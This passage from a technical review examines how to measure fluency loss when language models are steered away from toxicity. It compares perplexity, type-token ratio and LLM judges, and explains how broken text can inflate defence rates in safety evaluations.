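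Researchers normally measure the fluency of steered output by computing the finished text's perplexity under a second, unsteered model. *A Coin Flip Per Token* used GPT-2 for this. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used OLMo2-13B. They chose an outside model because an intervention can change the steered model's probabilities in unknown ways. The steered model would also tend to assign high probability to its own repetition loops, since it has just generated them. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable.

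Perplexity detects some damage that n-gram entropy misses, such as disconnected fragments and shuffled words, which are hard to predict and so have high perplexity. Its main failure is on loops. After two or three repetitions, a good language model assigns the next one a high probability, and the perplexity falls. Macocco and colleagues report a perplexity of only 4.29 for a text that keeps repeating "Carrots are carrot", compared with 50.31 for the grammatical question "What is the sound of the carrot?"

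The question scores badly partly because "sound" and "carrot" rarely occur together, and partly because it is short. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because they have little context, and a short text has few later tokens to offset them. Original prose can also score badly. One fine-tuned model described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict.

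Averaging perplexity over many outputs adds two difficulties. Perplexity has no upper limit, so one extreme output can dominate the mean. If nine outputs have a perplexity of 15 and a tenth has 1,500, the mean is 163.5, although the median is still 15. Loops and fragments can also cancel out in the mean. If half the outputs were loops with a perplexity of 4 and half were fragments with a perplexity of 26, the mean would be 15, the same as for ordinary text. Researchers should plot or tabulate the whole distribution and check both ends.

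### The steered model's perplexity on human text

Some evaluations measure how well the steered model predicts each token in text written by people, such as encyclopedia articles. If perplexity rises from 10 without steering to 14 with it, steering has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language.

A steered model's perplexity on human-written text measures how much steering damages its general predictions, but doesn't evaluate the text it generates. In this test, the model predicts each token from the human text before it, whereas in real use it continues from its own output. It may therefore predict articles fairly well and still fall into repetitive loops when it writes. A paper that reports perplexity should state which model scored the text and who or what wrote it.

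Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model's own perplexity can also be misleading. They studied models copying strings of zeros and ones, and proved that if a common type of transformer copies some arbitrarily long string correctly and with high confidence, there must also be a string that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. In a test with Gemma-3 4B, they compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the two perplexities drew closer, while the model became very unlikely to copy the second string correctly.

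Perplexity averages over tokens, so a bad prediction of one crucial token may barely change it. If a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the crucial token a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is about 1.015, compared with 1.010 if all 1,000 had a probability of 0.99. The paper's second argument is that perplexity also depends on confidence, so a more accurate model can score worse. A model that always makes a two-way choice with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an average log-perplexity of 0.325. A model that is right 92% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse score of 0.378.

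The paper is about choosing between models and does not test steering. Its argument about confidence applies most directly to a steered model's perplexity on human text, because steering may change confidence as well as accuracy. The averaging problem also affects outside scoring, because a long output may have an ordinary perplexity even if its last few words break down.

### Type-token ratio, distinct-n and repeated n-grams

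The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n is the same calculation for n-grams, so distinct-2 is the number of different bigrams divided by the total number of bigrams. The share of repeated n-grams is often defined as 1 minus distinct-n, which counts every occurrence of an n-gram after the first as a repeat.

Macocco and colleagues quote an output that repeats "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." One copy of the sentence has 10 words, of which 6 are different, so its type-token ratio is 0.60. Two copies have 20 words but still 6 different ones, so the ratio drops to 0.30. Distinct-2 drops from 0.67 to 0.37.

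These ratios take very little computation and detect loops reliably. Like n-gram entropy, they fail to detect shuffled words. A list of unrelated words, each used once, has the highest possible type-token ratio, 1. The ratios also fall as a text grows, while entropy rises. Words such as "the" and "of" recur in any long text, so a short refusal has a very high type-token ratio. A researcher can reduce this bias by comparing passages of equal length.

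The next table shows three measures for texts from Macocco and colleagues. The perplexities are also theirs, and the other two columns are based on word counts that ignore punctuation and capitals.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 | 1.58 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as food | 5.15 | 0.58 | 4.42 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 2.41 |

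Perplexity ranks the broken text best of the three. The other two measures correctly rank it last but order the two fluent texts differently, mainly because one text is longer.

Some researchers merge two measures into one number. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) divides the square of distinct-2 by the logarithm of perplexity, so that a text cannot score well by repeating common phrases. The looped carrot text would score about 0.02 and the short question about 0.26, which ranks them correctly. But readers can't tell from a merged score whether a low value comes from repetition or from improbable wording, so it is better to publish both measures as well.

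### Ratings by a language model or by people

Human raters can recognise loops, fragments and bad grammar while accepting an unusual but well-formed sentence. Researchers may ask them to compare two texts, as Meng and colleagues did, or to score each text on a fixed scale. In a toxicity test, the instructions should separate fluency from content, so that raters don't penalise a grammatical insult or excuse polite fragments.

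Human rating is slow and expensive, and people do not always agree. Many researchers therefore give the rating instructions to a large language model, an arrangement known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-32B, in a version trained to follow instructions, with a scale from 0 to 2:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | not fluent and highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive |
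| 1 | somewhat fluent, with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing |
| 2 | fluent and almost perfect |

The judge's instructions were to ignore whether the text was complete, relevant or informative. The judge gave its score first, then an optional explanation. Scores given in this order agreed better with human ratings than scores given after an explanation, and each rating used 10 tokens instead of about 150.

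To validate the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency scores matched the judge's in 1,004 cases, differed by one point in 169 and by two in 15. The linear kappa was 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the linear version counts a two-point difference as twice as serious as a one-point difference. By a common convention, values above 0.60 indicate substantial agreement.

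The judge is therefore usable but not a replacement for human raters. Several of the paper's authors rated the same 30 outputs, and their kappa with one another averaged 0.82 across all the qualities they scored. That sample is small, and they may have understood the scale more uniformly than outside raters would.

A three-point scale is also coarse. Instruction-tuned models averaged close to the maximum fluency score of 2, which left little room to show differences between good texts. Rubrics in which a judge also scores the toxicity of the same output raise further problems.

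### How the measures compare with judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between judged fluency and measures that take little compute on steered text. They tested eight models: the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and of SmolLM3 with 3 billion.

They compared five ways of adding or removing a property of the output. Two don't involve steering: instructions in the prompt, and supervised fine-tuning with a small set of extra weights. The other three change hidden states:

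- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference between two sets of examples, as in the standard recipe for a steering vector.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) adds a direction taken from a classifier that separates the two sets.
- Linear AcT applies a linear map that moves the hidden states of one set towards those of the other.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make the models write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the colour red. The prompts were 100 general requests, such as "Describe a place" or "Tell a story". For every combination of concept, model and method, they generated 1,000 outputs of up to 100 tokens. When steering succeeded in adding a concept, the text became significantly less fluent. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove toxicity.

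The researchers then averaged each measure for every combination of model and method, counting no intervention as a method, which gave 48 averages. They compared these using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the combinations in the same order and 0 if there is no consistent relation between the orders. Perplexity had a correlation of 0 with judged fluency, and the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81, the highest of the measures that are easy to compute.

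The result for perplexity fits the examples above. Perplexity was low for both simple fluent text and loops, and high for both abnormal text and the ornate prose of fine-tuned models. But the zero partly reflects which methods were compared. Perplexity might track fluency much better as the strength of a single steering method increases, especially if the damaged text consists of fragments. The paper acknowledges that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models with one another.

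There are also reasons not to treat the type-token ratio as a general measure of fluency:

- **The correlations come from adding a concept.** A model steered too strongly towards carrots tends to repeat "carrot", which is exactly what the ratio detects. Steering away from toxicity has no such target word, so the damage may look different.
- **The judge's instructions name repetition as a reason for a score of 0.** Some of the agreement between the judge and a measure of repetition is therefore built in.
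- **The data points are averages.** A correlation across 48 averages doesn't show how well the ratio identifies individual broken outputs.
- **Subtler damage may not involve repetition.** The researchers themselves doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for better steering methods, whose side effects might be less obvious than a loop.

The estimates are also somewhat uncertain because they rest on only 48 points. If the points were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.68 to 0.89 for the type-token ratio and −0.28 to 0.28 for perplexity. The points share models and methods, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. But the gap between the two measures is too wide for this uncertainty to change the conclusion about concept injection.

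The researchers did not repeat the fluency comparison on the toxicity outputs. They had used prompts designed to provoke abuse, which they found tend to make the text somewhat monotonous and unnatural even before any intervention. A toxicity study therefore needs fluency scores for the unsteered model on the same prompts. Otherwise, researchers may blame steering for damage that the prompts caused.

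### Choosing measures for a test

The cheap measures fail on different kinds of text:

| Kind of output | N-gram entropy | Outside perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | low | low, so it looks good | low |
| A long sentence repeated | can look acceptable | low, so it looks good | low |
| Shuffled words or fragments | high, so it looks good | high | high, so it looks good |
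| Short, fluent refusal | low, so it looks bad | varies with the wording | high |
| Unusual but fluent prose | high | high, so it looks bad | high |

A study needs at least two measures of fluency that fail in different ways. N-gram entropy and the type-token ratio are a poor pair because shuffled words can score well on both. Perplexity under an outside model, combined with a measure of repetition, covers both loops and fragments. *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model* (2026) shows the need for both in unsteered text. One model had good perplexity but repeated 7.33% of its four-token sequences, compared with 0.03% for a simple baseline. Low repetition did not guarantee quality either, since the baseline's longer texts matched human writing poorly.

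For continuations of a prompt, a sensible minimum is to report perplexity under an outside model and the share of repeated three- or four-word sequences, with all outputs cut to the same length. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reported this combination in its toxicity test on Gemma-2 2B. Both measures rose as the researchers steered a larger share of the tokens, which is much stronger evidence of damage than a change in either alone. They also used a repetition penalty, a decoding setting that makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. The penalty can suppress loops without fixing their cause, so it should be the same for the steered and unsteered models.

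Raw n-gram entropy measures fluency poorly in answers to harmful questions, because good answers may be short and short text tends to have lower entropy. Average length, repetition adjusted for length and a judge's fluency rating are more informative. The judge's instructions should state that a brief refusal can be fully fluent.

For any measure of fluency, the share of outputs that fail a check is often more useful than the average score. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering towards different moral values, measured fluency by average length and the rates of repetition and gibberish. A toxicity study could base its thresholds for failure on the unsteered outputs, for instance by flagging any text that is more repetitive than 99% of them or has unusually high or low perplexity.

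All these measures apply to one output at a time, so a steered model that answered every prompt with the same pleasant sentence could do well on each of them. To detect this, Macocco and colleagues converted the outputs into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar the vectors were. They used the same technique to check whether an output was related to its prompt.

Automatic measures that take little compute can be run on every output, while a judge or human raters can check a random sample and all the flagged outputs. Checking the flagged outputs can reveal only false alarms, so the random sample is essential for finding damage that the automatic measures missed.

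## Why steering away from toxicity damages text

A steering vector meant to reduce toxicity also changes other properties of the text, and the model carries those changes into later layers and tokens. Researchers have measured some steps of this process directly, while the others are plausible and fit the results. Much of the evidence comes from steering for properties other than toxicity.

### The same push for every token

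Ordinary steering adds λv to the hidden state at every step, whether or not toxic text is likely to follow. On a neutral prompt there is little toxicity to remove, so adding λv mostly has side effects.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, using bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. They built vectors from 32 sentences about bananas and 32 refusals, and used them to steer a model away from bananas. With the averaged-difference vector, the model continued an unrelated fairy tale about an old man in a forest with a remark about programming. With the same vector at the same strength, it still wrote "bananas" in response to a prompt about a monkey's breakfast. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

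### What else the vector carries

The averaged-difference recipe keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the toxic examples are mostly about politics and the non-toxic ones mostly about cooking, the vector points from politics to cooking as well as from abuse to civility. Abusive comments are probably also more informal than civil ones, so the vector would point towards formality too.

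*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how the topics of the examples affect steering for ten concepts, though toxicity was not its subject. The researchers built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90% from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the steering score of a simple averaged vector fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated). Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583.

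*DESTEIN* discarded pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts to which the model gave very different probabilities, because such a gap might reflect fluency or coherence instead of toxicity. A steering vector built from those pairs could change fluency directly.

It is less clear how much this matters for toxicity. In a test of *DESTEIN* on 100 prompts, replacing the matched pairs with unmatched texts from the same source raised expected maximum toxicity only from 0.203 to 0.216, and perplexity from 39.4 to 41.6. Toxic and non-toxic texts from the same source may already have similar topics, so careful matching might help more when they come from different sources.

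Vectors for harmful questions can also combine several behaviours. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) split an averaged-difference vector for unsafe behaviour into components and found directions for refusal among them. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

### Hidden states outside the usual range

During training, the later layers learn to process the hidden states that ordinary text produces. Adding a large steering vector can create a state unlike any of these, and the later layers may handle it badly. Researchers often call the region where ordinary states lie the activation manifold and describe strong steering as pushing states "off-manifold". *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added vector often had to be about as long as the hidden state, or longer.

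Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured how steering strength affects preference and utility. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a target trait and the other its opposite. Preference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Utility depends on the sum of those probabilities, so it falls when the model becomes less likely overall to give one of the two answers.

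Preference can improve while utility declines. Suppose the unsteered model gives a civil answer a probability of 3% and an abusive one 1%, and steering changes these to 0.4% and 0.05%. The civil answer was three times as likely as the abusive one and is now eight times as likely, but their combined probability has dropped from 4% to 0.45%. The lost probability has moved to other outputs, some of which may be nonsense. Utility is an imperfect measure of damage, because it also falls when probability moves to a good answer in different words.

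For instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first grew roughly in proportion to steering strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range and then declined. To explain these measurements, the researchers assumed that states become harder for later layers to process as they move away from their usual region. The curves they derived from this assumption fitted the data closely, but other causes of a gradual decline could produce similar curves.

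Luo and colleagues came closer to testing directly whether unnatural hidden states damage text. They trained a separate model on one billion hidden states to learn what natural states look like. After adding a steering vector, they mixed the state with random noise and used the separate model to remove the noise, which moved the state back towards the natural range. In tests on Llama models, this made the text more fluent at the same steering effect, which suggests that unnatural states cause at least some of the damage. The tests covered sentiment, personas and 500 randomly chosen features, but not toxicity.

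Two other experiments suggest the same thing. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving hidden states along a curve fitted to natural states kept the outputs closer to natural ones than moving them in a straight line. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tested a new type of model whose later layers can discard unusual components of a state. This model's fluency fell less steeply under steering than a standard model's, although the two models may differ in other relevant ways. The researchers say only that unnatural states are "possibly" the reason for lost fluency.

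### How one damaged token affects the next

Each new token becomes part of the context, so one bad token can lead to others. If steering gave every token an independent 1% chance of derailing the text, it would derail about 18% of 20-token outputs and 72% of 128-token outputs. A test with short continuations could therefore miss much of the damage.

Repetition is the best-documented form of this damage. Macocco and colleagues found that frequent repetition within outputs explained at least part of the fluency loss under steering. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the steered model kept repeating "the determination of the method". Once a repeated phrase is in the context, the model is more likely to repeat it again, so the repetition can sustain itself.

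What starts the loop is less certain. *A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests that steering suppresses the most likely continuations and the model repeats phrases instead. Steering only the first 20 tokens could separate the causes. If the text stayed broken afterwards, the damaged context would be enough to sustain the problem. If it recovered, continued steering would be the more likely cause.

### How damage grows with strength

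In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared a range of steering strengths on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They took their steering vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. They looked for features that respond to profane and derogatory words and subtracted the direction of one such feature at every token.

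The tests used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with continuations of up to 20 tokens. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 randomly chosen outputs. At steering strengths of 1.5 and above, GPT-2 Small wrote almost only non-fluent text. With the most effective feature at layer 5, its toxicity came close to zero at strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, so its best toxicity scores came from text that was almost all non-fluent.

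Gemma's fluency stayed roughly stable across the same range, while its average toxicity score fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5. The researchers suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger, or that the two autoencoders' different designs may matter. They tested neither explanation. The strengths may also not be equivalent, because the researchers multiplied each one by the feature's highest recorded activation, which differs between features and models.

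The gpt-4o-mini ratings were fairly consistent. When the model rated the same 250 outputs three times, its scores matched in 87.6% of cases. This does not show whether the scores would match human ratings.

Both models also kept most of their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks at a steering strength of 2.5. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 Small on one benchmark. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the incoherence came mainly from trouble choosing replacement words, not from lost knowledge. The scores may also have held up because these benchmarks mostly have a model choose between given answers, so errors cannot build up over a long output. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still write coherent text.

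*DESTEIN* included an early curve of this trade-off for GPT-2 Large in 2024. Perplexity rose slowly as toxicity fell, until the text deteriorated sharply. By then the toxicity score was down to 0.030, so the researchers argued that nobody would need to steer harder. But even at the lower strength they used for their main results, perplexity had already risen from 27.3 to 37.8. GPT-2 Small collapsed before its toxicity got close to zero.

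*A Coin Flip Per Token* found a similar pattern in newer models. As steering strength increased, the reduction in toxicity levelled off, while perplexity and repetition stayed stable at first, then rose sharply. The researchers chose strengths just below the sharp rise. At one such setting, a rambling chat message lost its swear word and ended "im so tired of this", but otherwise barely changed.

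Some targets appear to have a range of steering strengths that does little damage to the text. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. For five of them, the outputs matched the target better as strength increased, and the score for fluency and format stayed high until the strength became large. The pattern was less clear for the other two.

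### Base and instruction-tuned models

Macocco and colleagues found that steering instruction-tuned models to write about a chosen concept had almost no effect. Most outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, which is probably the main reason they stayed fluent. Steering was also less effective in larger models, perhaps because they have stronger tendencies that are harder to change.

The resistance was weaker for toxicity, which steering usually reduced at least slightly. Goyal and colleagues also reduced toxicity in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Its average toxicity score of 0.31 fell by between 0.03 and 0.13 when they steered at layer 10, and by between 0.06 and 0.19 at layer 20.

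Steering can also damage instruction-tuned models. Both models in *Why Steering Works* were instruction-tuned, and their utility fell as steering strength grew. A strength high enough to overcome a model's resistance may therefore also damage its text.

Macocco and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept and gave more fluent text. But all three steering methods were better than both alternatives at removing toxicity. The alternatives were fairly light, however, consisting of ten simple prompts and fine-tuning on only 455 examples. Without a fluency comparison for the toxicity outputs, it is unknown how much fluency, if any, steering lost in removing more toxicity.

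### Steering only when toxicity is detected

Conditional steering is meant to avoid damaging the text by leaving the model unchanged when the text is harmless. Goyal and colleagues tested two versions. Per-input steering changes the whole sequence if any token activates a toxic feature, while per-token steering changes only those tokens. On GPT-2 Small, both kept the text much more fluent than constant steering but removed less toxicity, and per-token steering removed the least. On Gemma, conditional steering worked nearly as well as constant steering, but per-input steering at layer 20 produced noticeably more non-fluent text at the highest strength.

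Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, varies the strength continuously. At each steered layer, a simple classifier estimates how closely a token's hidden state resembles those from toxic text. The researchers trained these classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. If the classifier's output is g, between 0 and 1, then steering by addition becomes:

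h′ = h + gλv

At λ = 2, a token with g = 0.9 receives a push of 1.8v, while one with g = 0.05 receives only 0.1v. A researcher can therefore raise λ without disturbing neutral text much.

The researchers tested DSAS with existing steering methods on prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by more than 3%. The table shows toxicity in per cent for some of these methods. CAST, an earlier conditional method, switches steering fully on or off.

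| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |

DSAS reduced toxicity further in every comparison, but conditional steering is not always better than constant steering. On Gemma, the conditional method CAST left about three times as much toxicity as constant steering with plain CAA.

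The limits on perplexity and MMLU also favour conditional methods. Both are measured on neutral text, which DSAS is designed to change very little, and neither measures the fluency of replies to toxic prompts, where steering is strongest. Conditional steering protects harmless text, but the banana test suggests that it may still damage the outputs it steers. DSAS kept the fairy tale on course, but CAA with DSAS continued the monkey prompt with a muddled passage about numbered files, which avoided bananas but made no sense.

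DSAS also depends on its classifiers. If toxic and neutral states are hard to separate, g stays near the middle of its range for both, and the method behaves much like ordinary steering.

### Steering fewer positions

*A Coin Flip Per Token* takes a simpler approach and needs no toxicity detector. At each token, the method applies the vector with probability p and otherwise leaves the hidden state alone. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens achieved more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. The results for Gemma-2 2B show the same diminishing returns:

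| Share of tokens steered | Fall in average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 |
| 29% | 0.193 |
| 49% | 0.237 |
| 71% | 0.252 |
| 87% | 0.263 |

Steering 49% of the tokens reduced toxicity about 90% as much as steering 87% did. Perplexity and repetition kept rising with the share of tokens steered, so steering beyond 49% damaged the text further for only a small additional reduction in toxicity.

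The researchers kept λ fixed in this comparison, so steering fewer tokens also meant a smaller total push. The results show that a smaller total push can be nearly as effective, but not that skipping tokens at random is better than pushing every token more weakly. In a separate test on fear, the best strength tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell, which suggests that strength and share can partly replace each other.

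### Selecting narrower features

A vector that represents only toxicity should, in principle, have fewer side effects. Goyal and colleagues tested narrower features by using an autoencoder on Gemma with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000. Larger autoencoders tend to split one broad feature into several specific ones. Steering with the best single feature from the larger autoencoder left average toxicity 0.062 higher than with the smaller one, probably because each feature covered only part of what makes text toxic. When they combined the directions of several toxic features, the gap shrank to 0.01 and fluency held up.

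Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, chose features that respond much more strongly to the target subject than to general text, and set the steering strength separately for each model. Their calibration achieved at least 93% of the best possible gain in every model family they tested. They also developed a warning measure that distinguishes successful steering from steering that is too weak or so strong that it causes collapse. They tested the method on topics, so it still needs to be tested on toxicity.

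### Correcting the steered state

*A Coin Flip Per Token* used three safeguards. One restores the hidden state to its original length after steering, another limits how far the state can move along the steering vector, and the third is a repetition penalty. In a toxicity test on Gemma-2 2B, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to roughly a third. Because the researchers switched all three on and off together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and the repetition penalty alone could account for some of the improvement.

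Shrinking a steered state to its original length does not restore its original direction. In the earlier two-number example, steering with a strength of 5 moved the state from (1, 2) to (11, −8). Shrinking the result to the original length gives about (1.8, −1.3). This is much closer to the non-toxic average of (2, 1), but the second number is still negative when it should be positive.

### How the cost varies

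*DESTEIN* used the same method and strength on five models, with very different effects on perplexity:

| Model | Fall in expected maximum toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.190 | 19% |
| MPT-7B | 0.215 | 27% |
| GPT2-XL | 0.238 | 38% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.243 | 65% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.185 | 106% |

OPT-6.7B had the smallest fall in toxicity and the largest rise in perplexity. The researchers scored each model's text with a slightly larger model from the same family, so the percentages are only roughly comparable between models, but the differences are large.

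The damage also depends on where a method adds the vector. On GPT-2 Large, *DESTEIN* had a perplexity of 39 when it changed the attention outputs and 148 when it changed the feed-forward outputs. The feed-forward version was less effective as well, with about twice the expected maximum toxicity.

The safe range of strengths also differs widely between models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* used steering vectors of length 1 for both of its models, but a strength of 2 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 35 for Gemma-2 2B. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers still choose strengths largely by ad hoc tuning. Because the same drop in toxicity can reduce fluency by different amounts, anyone who changes the model, layer, strength or method needs to measure the damage again.

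## How broken text raises the defence rate

The defence rate counts every output that the classifier doesn't label toxic, so it adds two kinds of output together:

defence rate = share of fluent non-toxic outputs + share of broken non-toxic outputs

Steering can raise the defence rate by producing more coherent harmless text or more broken text, and many evaluations don't separate the two. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tests of steering mostly measure harmfulness and refusal rates. The paper cites earlier work that covered 17 safety datasets without checking whether the steered text was still coherent.

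### An example with 1,000 prompts

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher runs the same 1,000 prompts with and without steering and sorts each pair of outputs. The classifier labels all the broken outputs non-toxic.

| Without steering | Toxic when steered | Fluent and non-toxic when steered | Broken when steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 150 | 150 | 120 | 420 |
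| Fluent and non-toxic | 0 | 450 | 120 | 570 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 600 | 250 | 1,000 |

The defence rate rises from 58% to 85%. Of the 27 points gained, 15 come from toxic outputs that became fluent and non-toxic, and 12 come from toxic outputs that broke. Steering also broke 120 outputs that had been fluent and non-toxic. This doesn't lower the defence rate, because those outputs count as successes both before and after steering. The share of fluent non-toxic outputs rises by only three points, from 57% to 60%.

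The researcher could not work out the 12 points from the totals alone, which show only that toxic outputs fell by 270 and broken ones rose by 240. Breakage could have added anything from 0 points to the defence rate, if all 240 newly broken outputs had been harmless before, to 24 points, if all had been toxic. The researcher has to compare the outputs prompt by prompt, which is simple with greedy decoding. With random sampling, some outputs would change category even between two runs of the unsteered model, so the researcher also needs a second unsteered run to see how much of the change is due to chance.

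A short formula gives the contribution of breakage:

points from breakage = b × (t − w)

Here b is the percentage of all outputs that steering breaks, t is the share of those outputs that were toxic without steering, and w is the share that the classifier labels toxic once they are broken. In the example, b is 24%, t is 0.5 and w is 0, which gives 12 points.

By this formula, broken text could raise the defence rate of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B by up to almost 30 points on SafeEdit. On RealToxicityPrompts it could add at most 2.59 points, because the unsteered model's defence rate is already close to the maximum.

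### A mediator and not a confounder

It is tempting to call fluency loss a confounder, but in strict causal terms it is a mediator. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. If a researcher tested the unsteered model on harder prompts than the steered one, prompt difficulty would be a confounder. Fluency loss doesn't influence whether the researcher steers the model. Steering causes it, and it then affects the label:

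steering → broken text → "non-toxic" label

Steering did raise the defence rate by 27 points in the example, but the rate is confounded as a measure of suppressed toxicity. From the 85% alone, a reader cannot tell whether steering made the model less likely to write abuse or less able to write coherent text.

Researchers often deal with a confounder by comparing only cases in which it is the same, but doing this with a mediator can create a new bias. If a researcher deletes all the broken outputs and recalculates, the steered model has a defence rate of 80% (600 of 750) and the unsteered model 57.6% (570 of 990), an apparent gain of about 22 percentage points.

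But the two rates now cover different prompts. On the 750 prompts whose steered output did not break, the unsteered model already had a rate of 60%, because toxic outputs broke slightly more often than harmless ones. The gain on those prompts is 20 points. This figure does not account for the quarter of the steered outputs that are now useless.

### The case for counting a broken reply as a defence

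Some people will object that a broken reply is still a defence. If the only concern is whether harmful text reaches a reader, the steered model in the example did well, since it produced 270 fewer toxic outputs, even though 120 of those turned into nonsense. The argument is strongest for SafeEdit, where someone wanted instructions for a crime and didn't get them. An operator could also detect the loops automatically and show a standard refusal instead.

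If exposure to toxic text is all that matters, the ordinary defence rate is the right measure, though it gives a perfect score to a model that answers everything with one repeated word. But steering may not be the best tool for that goal. An operator could leave the model unsteered and block every output that the same classifier labels toxic. In the example, this would let through 570 good outputs and none labelled toxic, whereas the steered model produces 600 good outputs and 150 toxic ones.

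An empty reply can also seem offensive to users or make them think their device is faulty, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out. A reply that repeats one word over and over would probably have a similar effect.

The main problem arises when a paper uses the defence rate to claim more, such as that steering has made the model civil or taught it to refuse. Broken text is not evidence for either claim. The breakage may also disappear under different decoding settings. For example, a repetition penalty could stop the model from repeating itself, and the text it produced instead might be a refusal or might be toxic.

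### Pseudo-detoxification in edited models

The most direct measurements of this problem come from knowledge editing. In February 2026, Dong and colleagues edited six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 50 items from SafeEdit. They used DINM, an editing method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced together with SafeEdit. DINM finds the layer where the hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same attack differ most, then adjusts some of that layer's weights to make the safe answer more likely.

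Dong and colleagues wrote a program that counts broken replies by looking for severe repetition. It flags a reply if one token dominates it, if repeated n-grams cover much of it, or if it ends in a loop. The program does not flag milder repetition and cannot detect disconnected fragments, so it probably undercounts broken text.

With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and ten update steps, unsafe replies almost disappeared, but the replies of Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B consisted almost entirely of repeated sequences. Only Qwen2-7B still gave safe replies without noticeable repetition. If a safety classifier had been the only measure, these edits would have looked almost completely successful.

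The researchers then varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and 1 to 15 steps. On Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed nearly all the unsafe replies but made the text highly repetitive. At lower rates, unsafe replies declined gradually with each step while repetition rose, and both levelled off before most of the unsafe replies were gone. Other models showed similar trends, as did FT-M, a simpler editing method based on fine-tuning. Qwen2-7B was again the exception under DINM, but its text did break down under FT-M, so its resistance depends on the editing method as well as the model.

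The most extreme results partly reflect the chosen settings. For Mistral-7B, the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ was 50 times the rate Wang, Zhang and colleagues used. When Dong and colleagues chose settings by counting both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures, they settled on a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and only two steps for this model. The near-total collapse shows that a classifier can miss broken text, but it doesn't show how often DINM breaks text at its published settings.

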